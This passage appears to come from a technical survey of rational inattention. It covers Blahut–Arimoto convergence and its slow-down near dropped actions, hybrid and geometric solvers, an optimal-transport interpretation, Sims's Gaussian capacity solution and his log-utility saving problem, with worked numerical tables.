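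D( g*‖gₙ ) − D( g*‖gₙ₊₁ ) ≥ Σ p(x) ln( Z*(x)/Zₙ(x) ).

The right-hand side is the remaining shortfall in the objective, divided by λ. The shortfalls over all steps sum to at most λD(g*‖g₀). Since they never grow, the shortfall at step n is at most λD(g*‖g₀)/(n + 1). If the algorithm starts with k equally likely actions, this bound is at most λ ln k/(n + 1). Arimoto proved a bound of the same form for channel capacity.

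Engh cautions that the algorithm guarantees convergence of the objective but not of the marginal. This caution is unnecessary for a finite menu, because Csiszár (1974) proved that the sequence of distributions has a limit on the rate–distortion curve. His result for countably infinite menus is weaker.

Nobody knows g* in advance, so the bound can't be used to decide when to stop. *Successive Refinement of Abstract Sources* (2017) gives a rule that needs only the current factors rₙ(y), because the shortfall is at most λ times the logarithm of the largest one. This limit follows from the proof that the support condition is sufficient, with the largest factor in place of 1.

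### The guessing example, step by step

In the example with prior (0.6, 0.4) and exp(1/λ) = 3, let guess A start with weight g = 0.5. Then Z is 2 in both states, and the factor for A is 0.6 × 3/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 1.1, so its next weight is 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55.

| Step | Weight on A | Factor for A | Objective | Shortfall is at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.100 | 0.6309 | 0.0868 |
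| 1 | 0.550 | 1.068 | 0.6389 | 0.0596 |
| 2 | 0.587 | 1.047 | 0.6434 | 0.0417 |
| 3 | 0.615 | 1.033 | 0.6459 | 0.0298 |
| 10 | 0.686 | 1.004 | 0.6492 | 0.0040 |
| 20 | 0.699 | 1.0004 | 0.6493 | 0.0003 |
| Limit | 0.700 | 1 | 0.6493 | 0 |

The stopping rule is conservative. At step 10 its bound on the shortfall is 0.0040, while the true shortfall is about 0.0001. The objective is flat near its maximum, so the payoff converges well before the marginal does.

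The error in the weight shrinks by 25 per cent in the first step and by about 22 per cent a step near the end. Agmon, Benger and colleagues (2021) explain such rates in *Critical Slowing Down Near Topological Transitions in Rate-Distortion Problems*. Close to the solution, each update multiplies small errors by a matrix, and the largest eigenvalue below 1 determines how fast they shrink. With two guesses, the only relevant eigenvalue is the derivative of the new weight with respect to the old one. At g = 0.7 it equals 1 − 0.7 × 0.3125 = 0.781.

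### Actions on the edge of being dropped

This rate depends on how close an action is to leaving the consideration set. When the prior probability p of A is between 0.5 and 0.75, each step near the end removes a share (2p − 0.5)(3 − 4p)/(8p(1 − p)) of the error. This share is zero at p = 0.75, where the decision maker stops guessing B.

| Prior on A | Optimal weight on B | Error removed per step | Steps to cut the error tenfold |
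| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% | 8 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 22% | 9 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 11% | 20 |
| 0.74 | 0.02 | 2.5% | 89 |
| 0.749 | 0.002 | 0.27% | 870 |

The algorithm slows down because each step multiplies an action's weight by a factor. A tiny weight can therefore change only slightly in each step, and near the cut-off the factor is also close to 1. Exactly at the cut-off, the weight on B falls roughly as 3/(4n), where n is the number of steps, so it is still about 0.00075 after 1,000 steps. Beyond the cut-off, the weight again falls geometrically, and the ratio is the value of the support condition. With a prior of 0.8, for example, each step multiplies the weight on B by 0.867.

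Agmon and colleagues observed the same pattern with four possible actions. As they varied the price of information, actions entered the solution one at a time, and the number of iterations rose about tenfold near each entry. Their runs were faster when they started from the solution at a slightly lower price of information than when they started from equal weights.

In *Analysis of the Convergence Speed of the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm*, Nakagawa, Takei and colleagues (2020) traced slow convergence in computing channel capacity to unused symbols that satisfy the optimality condition with equality. They compared three channels that differ only in the third symbol. The error shrank geometrically when the best solution used that symbol and when the symbol was strictly worse than the others. It shrank more slowly when the symbol was unused but satisfied the condition with equality, and deleting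 the symbol restores geometric convergence.

Leaving a small weight on a borderline action barely lowers the payoff. In the guessing example at the cut-off, a leftover weight of 0.00075 on B lowers the objective by less than a millionth. The leftover weight matters more to an economist who wants to know which actions people consider at all, because every weight is still positive when the algorithm stops.

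### Newton steps away from the edge

Newton's method uses the curvature of the reduced objective as well as its slope. In the guessing example, it happens to go from 0.5 to exactly 0.7 in one step because of the starting point, but it usually needs several steps. It works badly near the edge, where a full step may make a probability negative and the equations for an interior solution no longer apply.

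In *Estimation of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, Zhu (2026) combines the two methods. Zhu estimates people's preferences from their choices, which requires solving the attention problem for every person and every simulated taste each time the parameters change. The solver begins with Newton steps and switches once to Blahut–Arimoto when a probability falls to 0.0001 or below. Before switching, it checks the factor by which a Blahut–Arimoto step would multiply each small probability. If an action has a probability of 0.000001 and a factor of 1.05, Blahut–Arimoto would need about 95 steps to bring the probability back to 0.0001, so the solver shortens the last Newton step.

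Zhu compared the solvers on 60,000 problems at each of three information costs. The last column comes from a second comparison with a stricter tolerance.

| λ | Solutions with a near-zero probability | Mean Blahut–Arimoto steps | Blahut–Arimoto, ms | Sequential quadratic programming, ms | Time saved by the hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 5% | 49 | 0.48 | 1.73 | 35% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 93 | 0.83 | 1.55 | 50% |
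| 2.0 | 30% | 140 | 1.23 | 1.46 | 48% |

Sequential quadratic programming, which repeatedly maximises a quadratic approximation and can set a probability to exactly zero, was the fastest general-purpose method that Zhu tried. Its speed disadvantage almost vanished at the highest information cost, where more solutions have probabilities at or near zero. In complete estimations the hybrid saved 40 to 49 per cent of the time, though Zhu ran only three pairs at each cost.

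### Searching for Z instead of g

Armenter, Müller-Itten and Stangebye (2021), in *Geometric Methods for Finite Rational Inattention*, solve for a point Z instead of the action weights g(y). They represent each action y by an attention vector, whose coordinate for state x is exp(U(x,y)/λ). The average of these vectors, weighted by g(y), has coordinates Z(x). The decision maker can therefore choose Z directly from the convex hull of the attention vectors to maximise Σ p(x) ln Z(x). The payoffs and λ determine the hull, and the prior p(x) enters only the objective.

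In the guessing example, A is the point (3, 1) and B is (1, 3). The hull is the line segment between them, and the best point on it is (2.4, 1.6), which is 70 per cent of the way from B to A.

Their example is a colour-blind traveller who cannot tell from the map whether the red or the green bus takes a detour, and the two cases are equally likely. The train has a payoff of 0, a direct bus 0.1 and a bus that takes the detour −0.9. The green bus gets a bonus of 1/3 because it is a double-decker. When λ is 0.7, the attention vectors are (1, 1) for the train, (0.28, 1.15) for the red bus and (1.86, 0.45) for the green bus. The first entry in each vector is for the case where the red bus takes the detour. The best point is (1.27, 0.82), on the segment between the train and the green bus. He takes the train 68 per cent of the time and never takes the red bus, whose value in the support condition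 is 0.81. When λ is 0.25, the vectors lie further apart and he uses only the two buses.

The point Z has one coordinate per state, however many actions are on the menu. The decision maker also never needs more actions than there are states, because she can reach any point on the outer boundary of the hull by mixing at most that many attention vectors. The approach therefore helps most when there are few states and many actions. In an example from Armenter and colleagues, a manager assigns each of ten workers to one of two tasks or dismisses them, without knowing which task is critical or which worker is unskilled. There are 20 states and 59,049 possible assignments.

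The change of unknown also gives a second optimality condition. If Z* is the best point, then Σ p(x) Z*(x)/Z(x) ≥ 1 for every other feasible point Z. The factors r(y) at any trial solution therefore average at least 1 under the true optimal marginal, so an action with a low factor can be common only if actions with factors well above 1 offset it. If the largest factor in a trial solution is 1.001, then all the actions with factors below 0.981 have a combined probability of at most 5 per cent in the true solution. An economist can compute this bound without finding the optimum, which resolves the difficulty about leftover weights.

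The paper finds Z with a form of sequential quadratic programming and tests the method on the problem of a seller who is uncertain about demand. With 200 prices and 200 states, it took less than 0.05 seconds, while Blahut–Arimoto took between 1 and 20 seconds. With 600 of each, it took under half a second, while Blahut–Arimoto took almost two minutes. Zhu found Blahut–Arimoto faster than quadratic programming, but used a general-purpose routine for the quadratic programming and, in the simulations, gave each person only three alternatives. The seller leaves most of the 200 prices unused, so Blahut–Arimoto must shrink many weights towards zero.

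Their second test, a portfolio problem from earlier work by Jung and colleagues, shows why accuracy matters. An investor divides her wealth between a safe asset and two risky ones. The earlier solution used a variant of Blahut–Arimoto that also moves the actions, and closed 60.7 per cent of the payoff gap between no information and full information. The geometric method closed 61.5 per cent. The difference is small, but the investor in the new solution rebalances more often and sometimes makes small adjustments. The paper's published version (2024) also applies the method to dynamic problems.

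### When capacity is fixed

With a capacity limit κ, the multiplier λ is unknown too. The usual method is to guess λ, run Blahut–Arimoto to convergence, compare the information used with κ, then adjust λ and repeat the whole calculation, usually several times. In *A Constrained BA Algorithm for Rate-Distortion and Distortion-Rate Functions* (2025), Chen, Wu and colleagues instead update λ by Newton's method within each iteration, so a single run reaches κ. They first circulated the paper in 2023 as *Variations on a Theme by Blahut and Arimoto*.

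Briceño-Arias and Le Treust (2025), in *Bregman proximal gradient method for linear optimization under entropic constraints*, keep the search over λ but solve a more general problem. In their leading case, two players repeat a game with a common cost, and only the first knows the states of nature. The second learns about them from the first player's actions, which can also affect the cost. If they don't affect it, the first player can use them purely as messages, and the second faces a capacity limit equal to the logarithm of the number of messages. The algorithm then reduces to Blahut–Arimoto. Briceño-Arias and Le Treust prove that the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/n and that a binding limit has only one multiplier.

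### Matching states to actions

Engh connects the algorithm to optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost, such as moving sand from several heaps into several holes. The entropic version adds a penalty for the relative entropy between the chosen plan and one that matches sources and destinations at random. If the sources are states and the destinations are actions, this relative entropy is the mutual information between them. Unlike in a transport problem, where both distributions are fixed, the decision maker chooses the distribution of actions.

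Suppose that she does have to use a particular marginal g. Her best channel then has the form

q(y|x) = g(y) exp( U(x,y)/λ − a(y) − b(x) ).

The functions a and b are called potentials, and they are the Lagrange multipliers on the two fixed distributions. The state potential b(x) makes the probabilities in state x add to 1, and the action potential a(y) makes the overall probability of y equal g(y). They solve a pair of equations:

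exp b(x) = Σ g(y) exp( U(x,y)/λ − a(y) ) and exp a(y) = Σ p(x) exp( U(x,y)/λ − b(x) ).

Her net payoff is λ times the sum of the two average potentials. Engh shows that a(y) minus its average is the gain, in units of λ, from moving overall probability towards y. Likewise, b(x) measures how much she would gain if state x became more likely. When she can choose g freely, b(x) becomes ln Z(x) and she can't gain by moving probability any further, which is the support condition again.

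In the guessing example, suppose she has to guess A exactly half the time. Solving the equations gives a net payoff of 0.625 and a potential for A that is 0.264 higher than the potential for B. Multiplying this difference by λ gives 0.24, so moving one percentage point of probability from B to A would raise her net payoff by about 0.0024.

Sinkhorn's algorithm solves the two equations when both distributions are fixed, by alternately computing b from a and a from b. It became widely used for transport problems after the machine-learning researcher Marco Cuturi showed in 2013 how fast it is. In Engh's approach, g is unknown instead, and the optimal a is known to be zero on the actions in use. Setting a to zero in the first equation gives b = ln Zₙ(x), and the second equation then gives a = ln rₙ(y). Multiplying gₙ(y) by exp a(y) gives the Blahut–Arimoto update.

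Engh interprets each update as a step uphill that raises an action's log weight by its marginal gain. He acknowledges that this is only approximate before the algorithm converges, because the computed functions are not yet true potentials. At equal weights in the example, the update uses a difference of ln(1.1/0.9) = 0.201 between A and B, while the true difference is 0.264.

The transport approach also covers infinite menus. Engh's existence result, for compact action sets and upper semicontinuous payoffs (those that never drop at a limit), has a short proof. Because the action set is compact, any sequence of marginals has a subsequence that converges to another marginal. Upper semicontinuity ensures that the reduced objective at that marginal is no lower than the limit of its values along the subsequence. So if a sequence of marginals brings the objective ever closer to its least upper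 bound, the limit of a convergent subsequence attains that bound.

He concludes that economists may replace a continuous set of actions with a fine grid. This requires slightly more than the existence of an optimal channel, because even a fine grid can miss a single price at which the payoff jumps up. If payoffs are bounded and continuous in the action, the value on the grid approaches the true value as the grid becomes finer. *The information bottleneck method* notes, relatedly, that Blahut–Arimoto finds the best probabilities for a given list of options but does not choose the list. Assuming compactness also excludes problems in which the action can be any real number, including the Gaussian tracking problem Sims began with, even though that problem has an optimal channel in closed form.

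## Sims's capacity limit and the one-variable Gaussian solution, 1998–2003

Sims started from a pattern in macroeconomic data. Variables such as prices and spending react slowly and smoothly to changes in other variables, but each also has less smooth, random movements of its own. Economists had several explanations for the slow reactions, including the cost of changing posted prices, other adjustment costs, and delays in receiving news or acting on it. But it was hard to explain the random movements at the same time. A cost of adjustment, for example, makes a firm change its price gradually, but it also smooths the random movements. In *Rational Inattention: A Research Agenda*, Sims (2006) argued that such mechanisms could match the data only with elaborate assumptions that were hard to connect to observation, even though the results depended on them.

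Signal extraction models came closer, because they make behaviour both slow and noisy. In these models, a person sees the state plus random noise and reacts cautiously because she can't tell one from the other. Luo and Young (2014), in *Signal Extraction and Rational Inattention*, trace the models to a 1960 paper by John Muth. But the models have to assume that the facts are hidden from her, even when they are public, as interest rates are. Sims suggested in 1998, in a passage quoted in lecture slides by Stevens (2022), that information theory could keep the appeal of signal extraction without "implausible constraints on the observability of data". The noise would come from the person's own limited attention.

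Sims had two reasons for measuring that limit by Shannon's capacity. First, Shannon had shown that a channel's capacity limits what it can transmit whatever the content or the medium, so an economist could hope to describe limited attention with one number and no model of the brain. Second, finite capacity makes errors unavoidable, because a price that can take any value would require infinitely many bits to follow exactly. Sims criticised several early applications for letting traders observe market prices perfectly while limiting what they could learn from other sources, even though the prices themselves carried information.

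In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) concluded that a capacity limit can play much the same role as signal extraction or an adjustment cost in standard models, but with different implications for policy.

### Attention and investigation

Capacity limits how much of the available information a person can use. Sims's decision maker divides a single capacity among everything that matters to her, so the opportunity cost of a bit is the benefit it would have brought her elsewhere. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) describes a manager's information cost in the same way.

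People and firms also pay for what Sims called "wiring", such as telephone lines, subscriptions and internet connections. Bits are a reasonable measure of wiring too, but the price per bit is different. For a large financial firm that trades constantly in many markets, wiring may cost as much as thinking about the information it carries, or more. For most individuals, wiring costs little by comparison, and they still have to decide what to do with the news that a faster cable brings.

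Bits are a poor measure of the cost of investigation. Sims's example is the head of a drug company, who might approve a clinical trial of a new drug, approve a focus group to compare two packages, or step outside to see whether it is raining. If each question has two equally likely answers, each action gives her one bit. The actions differ greatly in cost, so a capacity limit in bits does not help predict which she will choose.

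This boundary matters especially in finance. Some models let an investor halve her standard error about an asset's return as often as she likes, at a constant cost per halving. This is correct if the information is freely available and she only has to process it, but Sims objected that this is almost never true in asset markets. Traders who follow the market continuously are uncertain mainly about things that are not freely available, and less sophisticated investors cannot reduce their errors without limit by reading more.

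### The best channel for a normal state

Suppose a manager chooses y, the logarithm of her price, and x is the logarithm of her profit-maximising price. Her loss is (x − y)², which Maćkowiak and colleagues justify as an approximation to the profit function. Her prior for x is normal with mean zero and variance σ², and she can process κ bits.

Sims wrote that it is "not too hard to show" that the best channel is also normal. A short proof shows that a solution exists for this loss, although Hashimzade (2018) denies it in *On the solution of the variational optimisation in the rational inattention framework*. The proof uses the fact that a normal distribution has more entropy than any other distribution with the same variance.

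To see why, let f be any density with variance v, and let φ be the normal density with the same mean and variance. The logarithm of φ is a quadratic function, so its average depends only on the mean and variance, and it is the same under f as under φ. The relative entropy between the two is therefore

D(f‖φ) = H(φ) − H(f).

Since relative entropy is never negative, H(φ) is at least H(f). A normal density with variance v has entropy ½ log₂(2πev) bits.

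Now take any channel from x to y. After each action the posterior for x has some variance, and its entropy is at most that of a normal density with the same variance. Let D on its own stand for the average posterior variance. Because the logarithm is concave, the average posterior entropy is at most ½ log₂(2πeD). Subtracting this from the entropy of the prior gives

I(x;y) ≥ ½ log₂(2πeσ²) − ½ log₂(2πeD) = ½ log₂(σ²/D).

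With at most κ bits, D is therefore at least σ²·2^(−2κ). The manager's expected loss can't be lower than D, because her best action is the posterior mean, whose expected squared error is the posterior variance.

She can reach this bound. Let y be normal with variance σ² − D, and let x equal y plus an independent normal error with variance D. Then x has the right prior, every posterior is normal with variance D, and the action is the posterior mean, so every inequality above becomes an equality. The smallest possible loss is

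D = σ²·2^(−2κ).

Only this channel reaches the bound. Any channel that does must make every posterior normal with the same variance, and y must be the posterior mean. Then x equals y plus an independent normal error, and because x is normal, y can have only one distribution. Each bit of information divides the posterior variance by four, halving the standard deviation.

Shannon found the same formula for white noise. The proof compares the normal channel directly with every alternative, so it works even if the set of actions isn't compact.

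### Checking the general formula

The exponential formula leads to the same channel. With U(x,y) = −(x − y)², the factor exp(U(x,y)/λ) equals √(πλ) times a normal density for x, with mean y and variance λ/2. Suppose that g is normal with variance σ² − λ/2. Averaging over y adds the two variances, which gives

Z(x) = √(πλ) p(x).

In the support condition, p(x) then cancels:

∫ p(x) exp( U(x,y)/λ ) / Z(x) dx = (1/√(πλ)) ∫ exp( −(x − y)²/λ ) dx = 1.

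This holds for every real number y, so every possible price is in the consideration set. The posterior is normal with mean y and variance λ/2, so D = λ/2. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe this step as a fixed-point problem in which a normal marginal produces a normal channel, whose marginal must match the one assumed at the start.

The loss depends only on how far the manager's price is from the best one, and the posterior variance is the same after every signal. She therefore attends equally to high and low values of x.

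### One bit about a normal state

Let σ² = 1 and κ = 1 bit, so that D = 0.25. We can describe the same behaviour as a noisy signal followed by a cautious response. Let the signal be s = x + ε, where ε is independent normal noise. With normal variables, the reciprocal of the posterior variance is the sum of the reciprocals of the prior variance and the noise variance. Here 1/D is 4 and the prior contributes 1, so the noise contributes 3 and has a variance of 1/3. The manager's action is the posterior mean,

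y = 0.75s = 0.75x + 0.75ε.

In general, the noise variance is σ²/(2^(2κ) − 1) and the response coefficient is 1 − 2^(−2κ).

If the ideal price rises by 4 per cent, she raises her own price by about 3 per cent on average. She responds less than fully because a high signal is partly due to noise. If she set her price equal to the signal, her loss would be 1/3, the variance of the noise, instead of 0.25. The loss of 0.25 consists of 0.0625 from responding too weakly to x and 0.1875 from noise in her price.

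On the days when she chooses a particular price y, the ideal price still averages exactly y. Regressing the ideal price on her price therefore gives a coefficient of 1, while the reverse regression gives 0.75.

She could also use her bit to learn only whether x is positive. Her best actions would then be 0.80 and −0.80, and her expected loss would be 0.36. The normal channel also conveys one bit but reduces the loss to 0.25, because it does not use capacity to distinguish values just above zero from values just below it.

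| Bits, κ | Posterior variance, D | Noise variance | Response coefficient | Multiplier λ, per nat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.938 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.984 | 0.031 |

The last column is 2D, the rate at which extra capacity reduces the loss. At a capacity of one bit, it is 0.5 per nat, or 0.35 per bit. The first bit reduces the loss by 0.75 and the second by 0.19.

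### Paying for attention

If information costs λ per nat instead, the manager chooses D to minimise her loss plus her information cost,

D + (λ/2) ln(σ²/D).

The derivative is zero at D = λ/2. She can't choose a posterior variance above her prior variance, so this is the solution only if λ is below 2σ². When λ = 0.5 and σ² = 1, D is again 0.25, which takes one bit.

Once λ reaches 2σ², she pays no attention and always sets y = 0. The support condition confirms this. If she always chooses zero, its value for any other action y is

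exp( (y²/λ)(2σ²/λ − 1) ),

which is at most 1 exactly when λ is at least 2σ². Below that price the value exceeds 1 for every y except zero, so she would gain by sometimes choosing another price.

The cost of information alone determines how much error the agent tolerates. Her prior uncertainty determines whether she acquires any information and, if so, how many bits she needs to reduce the error to that level.

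Maćkowiak and colleagues solve a slightly more general case, in which the best log price is ax and the loss is r(ax − y)². The parameter a is the elasticity of the best price with respect to the shock x, and r measures the stakes. The weight that the manager puts on her signal is then

ξ = max( 0, 1 − λ/(2ra²σ²) ),

and her price responds to x with coefficient aξ. This makes responses to different shocks less equal than they would be with full information. Suppose that r, σ² and λ are all 1, and that one product has an elasticity of 1 and another an elasticity of 2. The weights are 0.5 and 0.875, so the prices respond with coefficients of 0.5 and 1.75. The second product responds 3.5 times as strongly as the first, although it would respond only twice as strongly if the manager knew x.

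Economists still use this case in applied work. *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges* (2023) derives people's attention to inflation from a quadratic loss and a normal prior whose variance can differ between two regimes. It then estimates attention in each regime and the inflation level that separates them.

The solution also assumes that the decision maker knows the value of attention. Barilla and Bhargava (2026), in *Ancestral Origins of Environmental (In)attention*, relax this assumption in a model where people inherit their beliefs about the value of attention to the environment. In the manager's problem with r = 1, λ = 0.5 and σ² = 1, a manager who believes that r is only 0.5 acquires half a bit instead of one, and her loss is 0.5 instead of 0.25.

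### Fixed noise and chosen noise

The equation y = 0.75s could also come from a signal-extraction model in which the noise is assumed to have a variance of 1/3. Luo and Young point out that an economist can always take the noise from a rational-inattention model and assume it instead of deriving it. Data from a single environment therefore cannot distinguish the two theories in this setting. Rational inattention does provide a reason for the normal noise that economists usually assume for convenience in signal-extraction models.

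The three theories differ when σ² changes. In signal extraction, the variance of the noise stays the same. With a fixed capacity, it grows in proportion to σ². A person who pays a fixed price per unit of information buys more of it when she is more uncertain. The table starts from the example with σ² = 1, where all three theories give the same result.

| What stays fixed | Response if σ² falls to 0.25 | Response at σ² = 1 | Response if σ² rises to 4 | Posterior variance at σ² = 4 |
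| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise variance, 1/3 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Capacity, 1 bit | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Information cost, 0.5 per nat | 0 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.25 |

Luo and Young prove the corresponding results for a state that changes over time. The response coefficient becomes the Kalman gain, which is the share of each surprise in the signal that a person adds to her estimate of the state. With a fixed capacity of κ nats, the gain is 1 − exp(−2κ), which does not depend on the variance of the shocks. With fixed noise or a fixed price of information, the gain changes when a new policy makes the shocks larger or smaller. If the noise in the signal-extraction model is always proportional to the shocks, however, that model is again equivalent to one with fixed capacity. This equivalence holds only for one variable, because with several a person can move attention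 from one to another.

In the example, a rise in volatility clearly distinguishes fixed capacity from the other two cases but barely distinguishes fixed noise from a fixed price, since the responses are 0.92 and 0.94. A fall in volatility is more informative because the person facing a fixed price stops acquiring information altogether.

Luo and Young argue that a fixed price helps to explain why consumption growth is more volatile relative to income growth in emerging economies than in developed ones. With fixed capacity, larger shocks alone cannot produce this difference, because consumption and income would scale up together. Fixed noise could produce some difference, so the case for a fixed price over fixed noise depends on the size of the effect.

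The distinction also affects policy advice. If people choose their noise, a central bank that makes the economy more or less volatile also changes what people pay attention to. Luo and Young cite Paciello and Wiederholt, who found that the best monetary policy differs between the two theories for this reason.

### The permanent-income consumer

Sims also applied the capacity limit to a household's spending decision. According to the permanent-income hypothesis, a household spends the annuity value of its total wealth, including its expected future earnings. When expected earnings rise, a fully informed household raises its spending immediately. A household with limited capacity needs many periods to learn how much its wealth has changed, so its spending responds gradually. Luo and Young describe the response to an income shock as hump-shaped.

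Luo used this model in 2008 to study two puzzles about consumption: why spending responds to changes in income that people could have predicted, and why it responds too little to unexpected changes in permanent income. We should expect both if people notice news late.

The household's spending also varies randomly because it makes errors in processing information. If these errors are independent across households, they largely cancel out in national data, but the delays in their responses remain. The model can then explain why total consumption responds slowly, but the random movements in aggregate data must come from errors that many people share or from some other source.

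The delay is longer when capacity is lower. If the effect of spending on wealth is ignored, a household with one bit per period has an average estimate that covers 75 per cent of a permanent change in the state in the first period and 94 per cent by the second, so the delay is short. With 0.1 bits per period, the average estimate covers only 13 per cent in the first period and takes five periods to cover half the change. In general, half of the remaining gap closes every 1/(2κ) periods.

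Slow reactions therefore require people to devote very little capacity to economic news. Sims thought this plausible because people have many other uses for their attention, but he saw that it creates a problem for the quadratic model. Economists often use a quadratic payoff as an approximation that is accurate when errors are small, and a household that pays so little attention to its wealth can make large errors.

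## Payoffs that are not quadratic, 2005–2008, and a dispute over the method

Sims took up this problem in a paper he circulated in 2005 and revised in 2006. By then several economists were applying his theory to prices and portfolios, and they assumed that uncertainty was normally distributed both before and after learning. Sims objected that this assumption leaves out a central idea of the theory, that people choose the kind of uncertainty they are left with as well as its amount. A normal posterior is optimal when the loss is quadratic, but most of these papers used other payoffs. To find out what happens with other payoffs, he solved a small saving problem.

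### A saver who does not know her wealth

A person has wealth w. She spends c now and the rest, w − c, later, with no interest and no discounting. Her payoff is ln c + ln(w − c), so with full information she would spend half now. She can't spend more than she has, but she knows her wealth only through a prior p(w) and whatever she learns before spending.

Sims let her choose the joint density f(c,w) of spending and wealth. Averaged over spending, it has to give back the prior p(w), so choosing f amounts to choosing the channel q(c|w). The first-order condition is

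ln( c(w − c) ) = λ ln( f(c,w)/g(c) ) + μ(w),

where g(c) is the marginal density of spending and μ(w) is the multiplier that keeps the density of wealth at p(w). The ratio f(c,w)/g(c) is her posterior for wealth when she spends c. Writing h(w|c) for this posterior, and α from now on for 1/λ, we get

h(w|c) = ν(w) c^α (w − c)^α for w > c.

The function ν(w) is exp(−αμ(w)), which is p(w)/Z(w) in the notation of the general formula.

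The posterior begins at w = c, so she never overspends, although neither her wealth nor her spending can be worked out from the other. Sims compared her to a shopper who has to put a few things back at the checkout, or a driver who buys ten dollars' worth of petrol without working out how many gallons that is.

### The posterior under log utility

The posterior has to integrate to 1 at every level of spending that she uses. Sims tried ν(w) = ν₀ w^(−2α−1), where ν₀ is a constant. Let v = w/c − 1, which is the ratio of what she saves to what she spends. Then

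∫ ν₀ w^(−2α−1) c^α (w − c)^α dw = ν₀ ∫ v^α (1 + v)^(−2α−1) dv,

where the first integral runs from c to infinity and the second from zero to infinity. Every power of c cancels, so one value of ν₀ works for all levels of spending.

Sims asked in passing whether this was the only ν that works. It is, if the consumer uses every positive level of spending. When α = 1, for example, the condition is that the integral of ν(w)(w − c) from c to infinity equals 1/c for every c. Differentiating both sides twice gives ν(c) = 2/c³, which is Sims's function. For any whole number α, differentiating α + 1 times determines ν in the same way. Other values of α lead to an Abel integral equation, which also has a single solution.

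The density of v, proportional to v^α (1 + v)^(−2α−1), is a beta-prime distribution with parameters α + 1 and α. This is the F distribution of statistical tests, with 2α + 2 and 2α degrees of freedom, multiplied by (α + 1)/α. It is skewed, with a long upper tail. Its standard formulas give

- a peak at w = (2 − 1/(α + 1))c;
- a mean of 2αc/(α − 1), if α is above 1.

Sims's paper instead gives a peak at (2 − 1/(α − 1))c and a mean of (2 + 1/(α − 1))c. These can't be right. At α = 2, the value he used in his graphs, his formula puts the peak at w = c, where the density is zero. Hashimzade also calculated the mean while arguing that the solution does not exist, and her formula agrees with 2αc/(α − 1).

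| Information cost λ, per nat | Likeliest wealth | Average wealth | Average share of wealth spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.91c | 2.22c | 48% |
| 0.25 | 1.80c | 2.67c | 44% |
| 0.5 | 1.67c | 4.00c | 40% |
| 1 | 1.50c | infinite | 33% |

The last column is α/(2α + 1), the mean of c/w. As the information cost falls, all three measures approach their full-information values, where wealth is exactly 2c.

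### Information costs and saving

The table suggests that people who know less about their wealth save more of it. Sims called this precautionary saving due to information costs. The effect does not depend on the F distribution. Whatever she has learned, the best c satisfies

1/c = E[ 1/(w − c) ],

with the average taken under her posterior. Since 1/(w − c) is a convex function of w, the right-hand side is at least 1/(E[w] − c), so c is at most half of her expected wealth. Averaging over everything she might learn, she spends at most half of her average wealth under any prior and any channel. With full information she would spend exactly half.

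With quadratic utility the effect disappears, because marginal utility is linear and she always spends half of her expected wealth. If she is allowed to spend a negative amount or more than she has, the posterior for w is normal with mean 2c and variance 2λ. This follows from the earlier result with w/2 as the state. Sims gave the variance as λ because he took ν(w) to be constant, but with a constant ν the posterior does not integrate to 1 at every c.

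His third case is a risk-neutral person who discounts the future, with payoff c + β(w − c) and β below 1. She would like to spend everything now, and holds back only because she might exceed the limit. Taking ν(w) proportional to exp(−αw) gives a posterior in which her saving w − c is exponential with mean λ/(1 − β). If β = 0.9 and λ = 0.01, she leaves 0.1 unspent on average, and halving the cost of information halves that amount. She uses capacity to match her spending to her wealth only where this helps her know where the limit is.

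Sims described this as the opposite of the log case, because better information leads her to save less. But the formulas show that lower information costs also reduce average saving under log utility. The reasons differ, since the log saver fears having little left for later, while this saver is only avoiding the budget limit.

Tutino (2008), in *The Rigidity of Choice*, extended the problem to many periods and found a precautionary motive there too. In her model, bad news about income reduces households' spending by more, and for longer, than good news raises it. A model with quadratic utility and normal uncertainty cannot produce this asymmetry.

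### Which priors lead to this posterior

Sims claimed that the form of the posterior does not depend on the prior, as long as the density has full support (is positive everywhere it could be). He was inconsistent about which density he meant, the prior density of wealth or the joint density f. The claim is false if he meant the prior.

Posteriors must average to the prior. In the guessing example, the posteriors of 0.75 and 0.25 stayed optimal exactly when the prior lay between them. Here, the prior must be a mixture of the posteriors h(w|c) over different levels of spending. That is, wealth must have the same distribution as c(1 + v), with c and v independent. Similarly, in the normal case, the prior must be the distribution of y plus an independent normal error of variance λ/2.

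This rules out most of the priors that an economist might choose:

- Every posterior extends to unlimited wealth, so no prior with a maximum is a mixture of them.
- The upper tail of each posterior falls like w^(−α−1), so the average of w^α is infinite. At λ = 0.5, this excludes every prior with a finite variance.
- A lognormal prior has full support, but its tail is too thin at any cost of information.

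Sims wrote that he could not easily find a distribution of spending that would make the prior itself a scaled F. There is one when the prior has the same α as the posterior. If w has the beta-prime distribution with parameters α + 1 and α, then c must have the beta-prime distribution with parameters α + 1 and 2α + 1. At α = 2 the two densities are

p(w) = 12w²/(1 + w)⁵ and g(c) = 105c²/(1 + c)⁸.

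The normalising factor is then Z(w) = w⁷/(1 + w)⁵, so p(w)/Z(w) = 12w^(−5), as Sims's solution requires. The support condition holds with equality at every c, so this channel is optimal. It carries 0.583 nats, or 0.84 bits.

| Wealth | Spending with full information | Median spending at λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 4.50 | 1.34 |

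Median wealth under this prior is 1.59. Someone with a wealth of 9 spends little because she usually believes she is much poorer. Average spending is 0.75, half what it would be with full information.

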